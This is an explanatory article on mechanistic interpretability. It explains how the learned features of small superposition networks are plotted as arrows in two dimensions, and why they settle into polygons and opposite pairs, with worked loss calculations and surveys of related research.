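# Plotting the learned features of small neural networks in two dimensions: polygons, opposite pairs and interference

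## What is drawn when a small network's features are plotted?

A neural network passes its input through hidden layers, which are lists of numbers between the input and the output. If a hidden layer has only two numbers, its state can be drawn as a point in the plane, and each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network has learned to represent, can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. These plots come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. They are interesting because a small network can learn more than two features, even though at most two arrows in a plane can be perpendicular to each other.

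The best-known example comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then restore all five. They repeated the training on inputs that contained more and more zeros. With few zeros, the network kept the two most important features, plotted as arrows at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the plot showed four arrows, in two pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it showed all five, spread around the origin like the corners of a pentagon. The pentagon arose through gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error.

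### The data and the network

In a real network, a feature might be a curve in an image or a reference to a particular person in a text. The toy network's input is instead a made-up vector x with n coordinates, and each coordinate x_i is a feature. Each feature is active with probability p and otherwise zero, so a feature is sparse when p is small. An active feature takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues chose sparse features because most features of the natural world seem to be rare. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

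At "90% sparsity", each feature is active with probability p = 0.1. With five independent features, 59% of inputs have no active features, 33% have exactly one, and 8% have two or more. Most of what follows depends on that last percentage being small.

The network itself takes two steps:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The first step compresses the n features into m hidden numbers. The second expands these to n outputs, adds a constant b_i (the bias) to each, and applies the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Elhage and colleagues call this network the ReLU output model. For n = 5 and m = 2, W has two rows and five columns, so the network has ten weights and five biases.

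The same ten weights write the features in and read them back out, since Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. A network could instead have separate weights for reading, but then each feature would have two directions, one for writing and one for reading, and it would be less clear which to draw.

Training minimises a weighted squared error, summed over the inputs and the features:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

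Here I_i is the importance of feature i. It represents how much the feature helps with a real task. For a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, a floppy-ear detector helps a lot, while some other detectors help very little. If I_1 is twice I_2, an error on feature 1 adds twice as much to the loss as the same error on feature 2. A feature can also go unrepresented, in which case its arrow shrinks to zero length and its output depends only on its bias. The best constant output is the feature's average value, p/2, so at p = 0.1 the network would output 0.05 for that feature whatever the input.

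### Why a column is an arrow

Suppose feature 1 alone is active, with value 1. Multiplying W by this input picks out the first column of W and ignores the others, so the hidden layer holds exactly that column, W_1. At half strength the hidden layer holds half of W_1. When several features are active, their columns add up:

h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … + x_nW_n

When m = 2, each column of W is a pair of numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The plot therefore shows all of W without any projection.

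The arrows also determine the output. To reconstruct feature j, the network takes the dot product of h with W_j, which for two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Writing out h gives

W_j · h = ‖W_j‖² x_j + Σ_{i≠j} (W_j · W_i) x_i

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the two parts signal and cross-talk. The signal is what the network should return, and the cross-talk is what leaks in from other active features. The dot product W_j · W_i determines how much leaks from feature i to feature j. Perpendicular arrows have a dot product of zero, so they do not leak into each other. These dot products form the overlap matrix WᵀW, which here has five rows and five columns.

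The leak is usually called interference. It is positive when two arrows point partly the same way, so that one active feature pushes the other's output up, and negative when they point partly opposite ways. In a regular pentagon with arrows of length 1, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while all other pairs are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.81. The table shows two inputs passing through such a network, with the biases set to zero for simplicity.

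| Output | Angle from arrow 1 | Feature 1 active, before ReLU | Feature 1 active, after ReLU | Features 1 and 3 active, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

With one active feature, the two large leaks are both negative. The correct outputs for features 3 and 4 are zero, and the ReLU turns −0.81 into exactly that. So the negative interference costs nothing, however large it is. The positive interference survives, and outputs 2 and 5 are wrong by 0.31 each. (A trained network reduces this error with slightly negative biases and slightly longer arrows.)

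The last column is much worse. Features 1 and 3 are both fully active, but the largest output belongs to feature 2, which is inactive. In the drawing, arrow 2 lies between arrows 1 and 3, so their sum points in the same direction as arrow 2. The ReLU cannot correct this because the negative interference now falls on features that should be on, reducing their outputs from 1 to 0.19. Overlapping arrows work well only if such inputs are rare, which is why the pentagon needs sparse features.

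### Superposition

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Five features in two dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so some interference is unavoidable. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that every feature in the set overlap with at least one other and that a single decoder be able to recover each of them to a stated accuracy. The second condition matters because a network has not stored features in any useful sense unless they can be read back, and overlapping arrows in a plot do not show that they can.

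Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The two often occur together, and superposition is a popular explanation of polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can also occur without it. If two features have perpendicular arrows along the two axes and both arrows are rotated by 45°, each hidden number responds to both features. The features still don't interfere, because rotating the whole picture doesn't change the angle between the arrows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise cautions that polysemantic neurons in real networks do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause.

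### The same network without the ReLU

Without the ReLU, the pentagon loses its advantage. The network becomes linear, x' = WᵀWx + b, and its best solution is essentially that of principal component analysis. That method finds the perpendicular directions along which data varies most, describes each data point by its position along the first few, and discards the rest.

For the linear case Elhage and colleagues, adapting earlier work by Saxe and others on how linear networks learn, write the loss in a form that shows what is at stake:

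L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum is the penalty for features that the network fails to represent. The second is the penalty for interference, which is squared, so negative interference is penalized as much as positive.

With five features of importance 1, a network that keeps two features and drops three has a loss of 3. The pentagon with arrows of length 1 adds nothing to the first sum but 7.5 to the second. This is the lowest possible second sum for five unit arrows in a plane, by a bound that Shi and colleagues give. Shorter arrows reduce the loss, but the best regular pentagon, whose arrows have a squared length of 0.4, still has a total loss of 3, the same as the network that drops three features.

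When the features are equally important, a linear network of this size keeps two dimensions' worth of information, but any pair of perpendicular directions in the five-dimensional input space gives the same loss. It is therefore not quite accurate to say that the network keeps only two features. When importance is unequal, the loss is lowest if the two dimensions represent the two most important features and the others are dropped. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) states this result for linear networks in general, which with m hidden dimensions represent at most m features without overlap and discard the rest.

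Sparsity does not change a linear network's best weights. If features are independent and each is active with the same probability p, lowering p shrinks every feature's variance by the same factor, and the best weights depend only on the relative sizes of those variances. Elhage and colleagues report that a well-optimised linear network reaches the same solution at every sparsity level.

With the ReLU back in place, the comparison comes out very differently. Feed the network each feature in turn at full strength, with zero biases. Dropping three features still costs 3, but the unit pentagon now costs 0.95, because only the small positive leaks count. (Why the arrows settle into a pentagon rather than some other figure takes a longer argument.)

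### Where the model came from

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published the toy model in September 2022 and acknowledged the earlier work it built on. Some of that work was on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Researchers had found that some directions in these embeddings carried meaning, which is the idea of a feature as a direction. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was close to the vector for "queen". Arora and co-workers later suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses might be a superposition of one vector for each sense. Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier use of superposition in artificial neural networks.

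The other line is compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is impossible in general, but if only k of the n entries are non-zero, on the order of k log(n/k) measurements can be enough. The toy network faces much the same problem, but it can apply only one matrix multiplication and one ReLU, whereas compressed sensing algorithms can search for the sparse signal that fits the measurements.

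"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) presented a trained network in which superposition could be seen directly. Until then, superposition had been a hypothesis about networks whose features nobody could list.

People still use the toy model partly because its features are known. They are the input coordinates, and their directions are the columns of W, so researchers can check a new method's results against them. In a language model the features are unknown, and researchers have to estimate their directions without any true values to compare. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes a way to split a network's weights into simple parts, and one of its first tests was the network with five features and two hidden numbers. The method could use up to 20 parts but used five, one for each arrow. These matched the true directions almost perfectly, and their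 lengths were within about 1% on average. An earlier method had found arrows about 10% too short, an error that would be very hard to notice without the true lengths.

Knowing the correct answer also helps when a method does less well. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) applies a different decomposition to a network of the same size. The reconstruction error is 19%, which the paper links to interference on inputs with several active features.

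Other recent work moves from the toy model towards larger systems. Guo and colleagues trained versions with 10,000 features to study how many a network represents as its hidden layer grows. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a single-layer language model. They found that the strongest direct connection from the text fragment "IN" raised the score of "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. One dot product between two arrows would have revealed such interference in the toy network, but Turner and colleagues had to measure the connection's effect on the model's errors across the entire training set.

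## How is such a plot made and read?

The arrows are the columns of W, so drawing them takes a few lines of code. It is harder to train a network worth drawing and to know which aspects of the plot are informative.

### From data to drawing

The experimenter chooses n, m, p and the importances, then generates random inputs. Since generating them takes almost no compute, training normally uses new inputs at every step.

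The next step is to train several copies of the network that differ only in their random starting weights. The example in tms_kit's *Basic Usage*, the introductory page of a code library for these models, trains ten copies side by side with n = 5, m = 2 and p = 0.01. At that sparsity, 95% of inputs have no active feature, almost 5% have exactly one, and about one in a thousand has more. An input with no active feature only penalises positive biases, so most of the data carries little information and training has to be long. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained networks with two hidden numbers for 50,000 steps. They computed every step from the whole training set and gradually lowered the step size to zero, and they thought all of these choices mattered for their results.

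The experimenter then keeps the copy with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues did this for their plots of five features in the plane, because training often stopped at a worse arrangement. A published plot is therefore often the best of several runs, and it does not show how often training gets there. (The comparison also needs a large sample of inputs. At p = 0.01 the loss on a small sample depends mainly on how many active features it happens to contain.)

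Both axes must have the same scale, or the angles will be wrong. If the horizontal axis is stretched to twice the scale of the vertical one, two perpendicular arrows, one 45° above the horizontal and the other 45° below, appear only 53° apart. Scale also matters when comparing panels. Henighan and colleagues first drew a row of plots at different scales. The arrows in some networks were far longer than in others, but this became visible only when they redrew the plots at a common scale.

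### Why the compass directions mean nothing

Two copies that have both learned a pentagon will usually not look alike. In one of them arrow 1 might point up, in the other down and to the left. The difference has no effect on the network. Let O be any rotation or reflection of the plane, so that OᵀO is the identity matrix, and replace W by OW. Then

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

The orientation of a plot is arbitrary and can differ between training runs. Rotating all the points together leaves WᵀW unchanged, and the output, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), depends on W only through WᵀW, so every input still gives the same output. For example, an opposite pair at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has the same overlap matrix as one at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), so both make the same network.

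If two weight matrices of the same size have the same overlap matrix, one is a rotation or reflection of the other. So the overlap matrix contains everything about the arrows that affects the output, and the plot adds only an arbitrary orientation.

Elhage and colleagues therefore rotated and flipped their solutions into a common position before showing them side by side, so they could see how the other four arrows moved when they changed how often one feature was active. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared thousands of solutions by rotating each one until a chosen arrow lay on the positive horizontal axis, then renumbering the rest counter-clockwise. To measure how different two solutions are, they tried every choice of arrow and took the best match. Renumbering is harmless only if the features are interchangeable.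 If they differ in importance, the plot needs colours or labels to show which feature is where. The procedure also leaves out reflections, so an irregular figure and its mirror image can still count as different.

All of this requires the hidden layer to have no activation function of its own. If the network also applies a ReLU to the two hidden numbers, rotating W changes which of them are negative, and so changes the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that in such a network the axes correspond to individual neurons and W can be interpreted directly.

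### Lengths, angles and missing arrows

Before adding the bias, the network returns a feature's input multiplied by the squared length of its arrow. An arrow of length 1 therefore returns all of the input, and an arrow of length 0.5 returns a quarter of it.

Lengths above 1 are common and do not mean that a feature is especially important. Chen and colleagues calculated the exact lengths and biases of several regular figures in the one-active limit, the extreme sparsity at which every input contains exactly one active feature. The arrows have length 1 and bias 0 in a square, 1.170 and −0.282 in a pentagon, and 1.321 and −0.618 in a hexagon. In more crowded figures, more negative biases suppress the leaks between neighbours, and longer arrows make up for the lost signal. Elhage and colleagues describe the same compensation but give the length as 1/(1 − b_i), which cannot be right as printed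 because a bias of −0.282 would make the arrow shorter than 1.

Arrows less than 90° apart interfere positively, but not every acute angle causes an error. A pentagon's biases cancel any overlap up to 0.282. For arrows as long as the pentagon's, this covers angles down to 78°, so if two of them were 80° apart, activating one feature alone would produce no output for the other.

Dropped features don't appear in the plot, so four arrows may come from a network with four features or with forty, and the caption has to give the number of features, n. Some authors draw lines between the arrow tips as a visual aid, but these lines don't represent anything in the network.

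### One input through the pentagon

Readers can follow an input through a trained pentagon using Chen and colleagues' values. Each arrow has a squared length of 1.370. When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the hidden layer holds W_1, and the five outputs are as follows.

- Output 1: 1.370 − 0.282 = 1.09
- Outputs 2 and 5, the neighbours: 1.370 × cos 72° − 0.282 = 0.423 − 0.282 = 0.14
- Outputs 3 and 4, the far features: 1.370 × cos 144° − 0.282 = −1.39, which the ReLU turns into 0

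The leak is 0.14, less than half the leak of 0.31 in a pentagon with unit arrows and no biases. In exchange, the feature's own output is now 9% too high. The table gives the same calculation for other inputs.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at strength 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at strength 1 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
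| 1 and 2 at strength 1 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 at strength 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an input's strength is below 0.21, the bias outweighs the signal and the output is zero. Above that, the output rises faster than the input, matches it at about 0.76 and then exceeds it. The outputs for neighbouring features stay at zero until the input's strength reaches 0.67. The network therefore reproduces its features only roughly, even though the plot is perfectly regular.

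The network handles the inputs in the last two rows badly. These weights are tuned for the one-active limit, where such inputs never occur. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network still outputs feature 2, as it did with unit arrows. No choice of biases could fix this, because in a regular pentagon W_1 + W_3 equals 0.618 times W_2, so the hidden layer is in the same state as when feature 2 alone is active at strength 0.618.

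### What the arrows leave out

The plot doesn't show the biases, and a bias can stop the network from returning a feature whose arrow looks normal. Suppose that one arrow of a square has length 1 but its feature has a bias of −1.2. Even at full strength, the output is 1 − 1.2, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the network never returns that feature, although the plot still shows a perfect square. Chen and colleagues found that training can linger near certain arrangements, including squares with one or more of these dead arrows.

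Conversely, a visible arrow sometimes belongs to a feature that the network has in effect dropped. In the pentagon, every output is zero as long as the hidden state stays inside a smaller pentagon around the origin, with sides 0.24 from the centre. If a sixth feature's arrow ends inside this region, that feature cannot switch on any of the other five outputs, and a sufficiently negative bias keeps its own output at zero too. The arrow can then point anywhere without changing the loss. Chen and colleagues show examples of such arrows and allow them lengths of up to 0.53, which seems too generous because an arrow of that length lying along arrow 1 would switch on output 1. Small stray arrows in a plot are often of this kind, and their direction is not worth interpreting.

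Two networks can have identical arrows but different losses. For example, suppose there are six features in the one-active limit, with five in a pentagon and the sixth with no arrow. If the sixth has a negative bias, its output is always zero and Chen and colleagues' loss is 0.0687. If its bias is 1/12, the feature's average value, the loss is 0.0618, which is 10% lower.

The plot also leaves out how often the features are active, which largely determines how well the arrangement works. Two or more features are active in a fifth of the non-blank inputs at p = 0.1, but in 2% of them at p = 0.01. The pentagons drawn from these two networks look much the same, even though the collisions in the last two rows of the table are ten times as common among the first network's non-blank inputs.

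### Companion views

Because of these gaps, authors often print more information alongside the arrows. Chen and colleagues put a bar chart below each plot showing the length of every arrow and the size of its bias, with colours for the sign of the bias. Dead arrows are easy to spot in this chart.

A second option is to draw the overlap matrix as a heatmap, a grid with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal holds the features' squared lengths and the other cells hold the interference between them. In the exact pentagon, every row contains 1.37 once, 0.42 twice and −1.11 twice. Unlike a two-dimensional plot, a heatmap works for any number of hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues used one for 20 features in five dimensions, with the biases in a strip alongside. In a network without superposition, the five most important features formed a diagonal of ones and had biases of zero.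 The remaining rows were empty, and their biases equalled each feature's average value. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes substantial values appearing away from the diagonal as compression increases.

The heatmap's weakness is that its patterns depend on the order of the features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five concepts in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair perpendicular to that plane. Listed in that order, the features give a heatmap with two clean blocks, one of three rows and one of two. Listing them in a random order breaks up the blocks and makes the structure hard to see, although the network is the same.

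For larger models Elhage and colleagues reduced each feature to a single bar. Its length is the length of the arrow, and its colour shows how much the other features overlap with it:

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is the arrow of feature i rescaled to length 1. The sum is 0 for a feature perpendicular to all others, 1 for each member of an opposite pair of unit arrows, and 2.06 for a feature in the exact pentagon. When the sum is 1 or more, some combination of other features can activate output i as strongly as feature i does. Squaring removes the sign, so the colour does not distinguish harmful overlap from the negative overlap that the ReLU removes. An opposite pair, for example, gets a high value even though it reproduces single active features perfectly.

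The last view colours the plane behind the arrows. Each point is a possible hidden state, and its colour shows which output would be largest there. A regular pentagon gives five equal wedges, each with an arrow down its middle, around a small central region where every output is zero. Collisions like that of features 1 and 3 are easy to see on this map. The map also shows when one feature's arrow lies in another feature's region, which means the other feature's output is larger even when only the first is active. If two arrows are 20° apart and have equal biases, this happens to the shorter one once the other is just over 6% longer. On the same background one can plot the hidden states of actual inputs as dots, as Henighan and colleagues did for their training examples. With sparse features, most dots lie along the arrows, and those in between come from inputs with several active features.

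### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Elhage and colleagues condensed the length and the overlap of a feature into one number, the feature dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The sum now includes feature i itself, which contributes ‖W_i‖². A feature perpendicular to all others therefore has D_i = 1, a whole dimension to itself. Overlap with other features makes the denominator larger and D_i smaller. A feature without an arrow counts as 0. Ivanov and colleagues write D_i using only entries of the overlap matrix, so rotating the plot does not change D_i. According to Shi and colleagues, D_i is identical to what other researchers call feature capacity.

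In an opposite pair of unit arrows, a feature and its partner each contribute 1 to the denominator, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. This value reflects two features sharing one line.

For a k-gon with arrows of length l, the angles from arrow i to all the arrows, including itself, are 0, 360°/k, 2 × 360°/k and so on. The denominator is l² times the sum of the squared cosines of these angles. Since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, that sum equals

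k/2 + ½ Σ_s cos(2 × 360° × s/k), with s running from 0 to k − 1

If k is at least 3, the doubled angles are again evenly spread around the circle, so their cosines cancel. The denominator is then l²k/2, and D_i = 2/k. D_i is therefore 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a square, 2/5 for a pentagon and 1/3 for a hexagon. The formula fails for k = 2 because the doubled angles are 0° and 360°, whose cosines are both 1. A pair therefore has D_i = 1/2, rather than the 1 that 2/k would give.

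The result does not depend on the length l, which is useful. One alternative adds up the squared lengths of all the arrows and treats the total as the number of features represented. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* objects that this total changes whenever the weights are multiplied by a constant. For the exact pentagon, the squared lengths add up to 6.85, which would mean almost seven features when there are only five. Its five values of D_i add up to 2, the number of hidden dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite a bound showing that the values can never add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions, and Ivanov and colleagues found totals close to this maximum in 3,200 runs with much larger networks.

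Different shapes can give the same value of D_i. If two opposite pairs of equal length cross at 60°, each of the four features has D_i = 1/(1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.4, the same as in a pentagon. The sum of D_i over all features distinguishes the two shapes, because it is 1.6 for the crossed pairs and 2 for the pentagon.

A square is the same figure as two opposite pairs at right angles. Arrows 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do arrows 2 and 4, and the two pairs are perpendicular. Under either description, each feature has D_i = 1/2 and the total is 2, so even the total doesn't distinguish them. If one pair has longer arrows, the square becomes a rhombus, but every D_i is still 1/2. The two pairs don't interfere with each other, so a network that has learned a square works like two separate networks, each storing two features in one hidden number.

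## Why do features settle in opposite pairs?

The smallest network that can form an opposite pair has two features and one hidden number, and working out its loss takes only a little calculus.

### Two features in one hidden number

With one hidden number, W is a row of two weights, so both arrows lie on the same line. Two choices of W are natural.

- W = [1, 0] keeps feature 1 and drops feature 2.
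- W = [1, −1] keeps both features, pointing in opposite directions.

Take the first choice, with both features equally important. The network returns feature 1 exactly and outputs the mean of feature 2, p/2, so the expected squared error is the variance of feature 2. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3, so the average of x_2² is p/3, and

loss from dropping one feature = p/3 − p²/4

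With W = [1, −1] and zero biases, the hidden number is h = x_1 − x_2 and the outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If at most one feature is active, both outputs match their inputs exactly, because the ReLU removes the negative interference.

Errors occur only when both features are active. Suppose x_1 is the larger. The outputs are x_1 − x_2 and 0, and the correct values are x_1 and x_2, so both outputs are too low by x_2. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has a mean square of 1/6, which makes 1/3 for the two errors together. Both features are active with probability p², so

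loss from the opposite pair = p²/3

The pair is cheaper when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Activity probability p | Loss from dropping one feature | Loss from the opposite pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

When features are rare, storing two as an opposite pair causes much less error on average than dropping one. A dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active, so its average error is roughly proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active. The pair causes an error only when both features are active at once, so its average error is proportional to p². If the features become ten times rarer, the average error from dropping one falls to about a tenth of its previous value, while the error from the pair falls to a hundredth.

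Without the ReLU, the pair would lose this advantage, as the pentagon did. The pair's loss would be 2p/3, at least twice the loss from dropping a feature.

The exact threshold depends on the values that active features take. Shi and colleagues work through a version in which each feature is either off or fully on. The pair then has a loss of 2p², because two active features always cancel completely. Dropping a feature and outputting zero for it has a loss of p, so the pair is better below p = 1/2. But Shi and colleagues point out that outputting the feature's mean is better than outputting zero. This lowers the loss from dropping it to p − p² and the threshold to 1/3. For any other distribution, Guo and colleagues give the loss from an unrepresented feature as p times the mean square of its active values, minus p² times their squared mean.

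### What the pair cannot represent

The hidden number h holds only the difference between the two features. If feature 1 has value 0.9 and feature 2 has value 0.4, then h = 0.5, the same as if feature 1 were active alone at 0.5. If both have the same value, h = 0, the same as if neither were active. No decoder can recover the two values from h alone, so the network's output can never show that both features are present.

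If features 1 and 2 are each active with probability p = 0.05, both are active on one input in 400, so the resulting failures add little to the squared error averaged over all inputs. The failures are more common among inputs where feature 1 is active, because feature 2 is also active on 5% of those and spoils the output.

A researcher who tests a hidden layer with a purely linear probe might also conclude that it represents a pair of features badly, even though the network recovers both almost perfectly. In the on/off version, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, at every level of sparsity. With a ReLU, the explained share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

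### When one feature matters more

Now let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance I. In a pair both features suffer the same average squared error, p²/6 each, so the pair costs (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping feature 2 costs I(p/3 − p²/4), and dropping feature 1 costs p/3 − p²/4. It makes sense to drop the less important one, and the pair is cheaper than that when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I), if I is at most 1

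p < 4/(5 + 2I), if I is at least 1

At I = 1 both formulas give a threshold of 4/7. The threshold falls to 0.44 at I = 0.5 or 2, and to 0.16 at I = 0.1 or 10. It is lower for unequal pairs because sharing the line causes errors in the more important feature, while the less important one contributes little. A feature with a tenth of its partner's importance still shares the line if both features are active less than 16% of the time.

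Elhage and colleagues mapped the same choice by experiment. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activity probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each point on this grid they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The colours on the resulting map, which they call a phase diagram, show the length of the second feature's arrow and its overlap with the first. The map has three regions: one where the network does not learn the second feature, one where the two features form an opposite pair, and one where the hidden number represents only the second feature.

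Next to it they drew a theoretical map, which shows which of three candidates, [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], has the lowest loss at each point. The two maps look much alike, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that the switch between arrangements is a phase change, meaning that it is discontinuous. In the calculation above for equal importance, the slope of the lowest available loss drops abruptly from 0.38 to 0.05 at p = 4/7. Physicists call this kind of kink a first-order transition.

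The theoretical map is weaker evidence for a jump than it looks, because it compares only three fixed sets of weights, and the best of the three can change only by jumping. The trained networks were not limited to those three sets, and their map is blurry around the point where the three regions meet.

### Three features in two dimensions

With a second hidden number and a third feature, we can also ask which two features should share a line if two have to. Elhage and colleagues gave two features importance 1, varied the importance I of the third, and compared four arrangements. The loss of each arrangement follows from the losses already derived.

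| Arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Drop the third feature | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop one of the other two | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Pair the third feature with one of the others | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| Pair the other two, and give the third its own dimension | p²/3 |

When the third feature is the least important, pairing it with one of the others gives a lower loss than pairing the other two. When it is the most important, the other two should share a line. The two dimensions then hold all three features, and the most important one has a line to itself. Once I exceeds 1, the threshold for sharing stays at p = 4/7 however important the third feature becomes, because that feature is no longer part of the pair. In the one-dimensional network, the threshold kept falling because there was no second dimension for the important feature.

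The same order appeared when Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden dimensions. As the inputs became sparser, the less important features formed pairs first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longer.

Elhage and colleagues' comparison omits the triangle, which has 120° between its arrows. The triangle makes no errors when only one feature is active, because all its interference is negative. But Shi and colleagues note that if all three features are equally active, the arrows sum to zero, as if no feature were active. For three equally important features, with unit arrows and zero biases, the triangle's loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8. The loss for a pair and a separate feature is lower, at p²/3, because only one pair of features can collide, compared with three in the triangle. When features are rare, the triangle's loss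 is about an eighth higher, and adjusting the arrow lengths or biases changes this very little. This calculation ranks the triangle second, although Elhage and colleagues remark elsewhere that an equilateral triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse features.

### The exact solution

Comparing a few candidates can't rule out a better set of weights. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, settled the question for two features in one dimension, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. McGrath left out the biases and calculated the expected loss for every possible W. To remove the ReLU from the integral, McGrath integrated only over the inputs for which the ReLU's argument is positive.

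Some of the minima were close to the candidates above, but one was new. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be w_1 ≈ w_2 ≈ 1/√2, so both arrows point the same way. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Both outputs equal the average of the two inputs, so if feature 1 is active alone at full strength, the network returns 0.5 for each feature. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could happen without correlated features.

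Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, solved the equal-importance case in full, again without biases. The loss has two kinds of minimum. In one, both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the other, the weights are opposite, each with a squared length of (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p). Each arrow in the opposite pair therefore has length 1 when features are extremely rare and 1.05 at p = 0.5. The extra length partly makes up for the signal lost when both features are active. The opposite pair has the lower loss when p is below about 0.582, close to the 4/7 (0.571) from the simple comparison.

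The two thresholds are close because the confused solution has exactly the same expected loss, p/3 − p²/4, as dropping one feature and outputting its mean. In the confused solution, each output is wrong by half the difference between the two inputs. The thresholds differ only because Gerraty allowed the pair's arrows to grow.

This also suggests that the missing biases contribute a good deal to the confused regime. If feature 2 is less important, a network with biases can drop it with a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), while arrows of equal length pointing the same way give a higher loss of (1 + I)/2 × (p/3 − p²/4). A network without biases cannot output a constant for a dropped feature. Pointing both arrows the same way at least makes the output for that feature positive on average, though a bias would do this better.

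In the exact solution, McGrath found that the best weights vary smoothly between some arrangements as sparsity changes, and took this to explain the blurry region in the phase diagram. Changing importance can also shift the weights gradually. If both features are always active and there are no biases, the best w_2 is about a quarter of w_1 at I = 0.1, 0.88 of it at I = 0.5 and equal to it at I = 1. But the switch between the confused solution and the opposite pair is abrupt in both McGrath's and Gerraty's calculations.

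McGrath's explanation of the blur is plausible but probably incomplete, because the networks in the phase diagram did have biases. Averaging nine models would also blur a sharp boundary if some ended in one arrangement and some in the other, which could easily happen near a jump. In Gerraty's solution, both kinds of minimum exist at every sparsity, so a network can settle in the one with the higher loss.

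### What a pair means

It is tempting to read two opposite arrows as two opposite properties, such as hot and cold. In the toy model this is wrong. The features are independent random numbers with no meaning at all, and they share a line because that is cheaper than dropping one of them. With three equally important features in two dimensions, any two could form the pair at the same cost, so the random starting weights decide which two do. (Data in which some features rarely occur together can favour particular partners, but rarely occurring together is not the same as being opposites either.)

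Opposite pairs also occur in language models. Researchers look for features in these models with sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite a model's hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined dictionary entries that are active unusually often, on more than 10% of text fragments. Many of these entries had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction.

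The two ends of such a line need not have opposite meanings. In one text given to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, one end of a pair was active on casino facts and the other on looking for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's hidden state towards one end or the other and had a second model judge which end the resulting text resembled. The second model rated 4% of cases unclear when it compared the result with examples from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the line may track which of two current topics is active, whatever those topics are.

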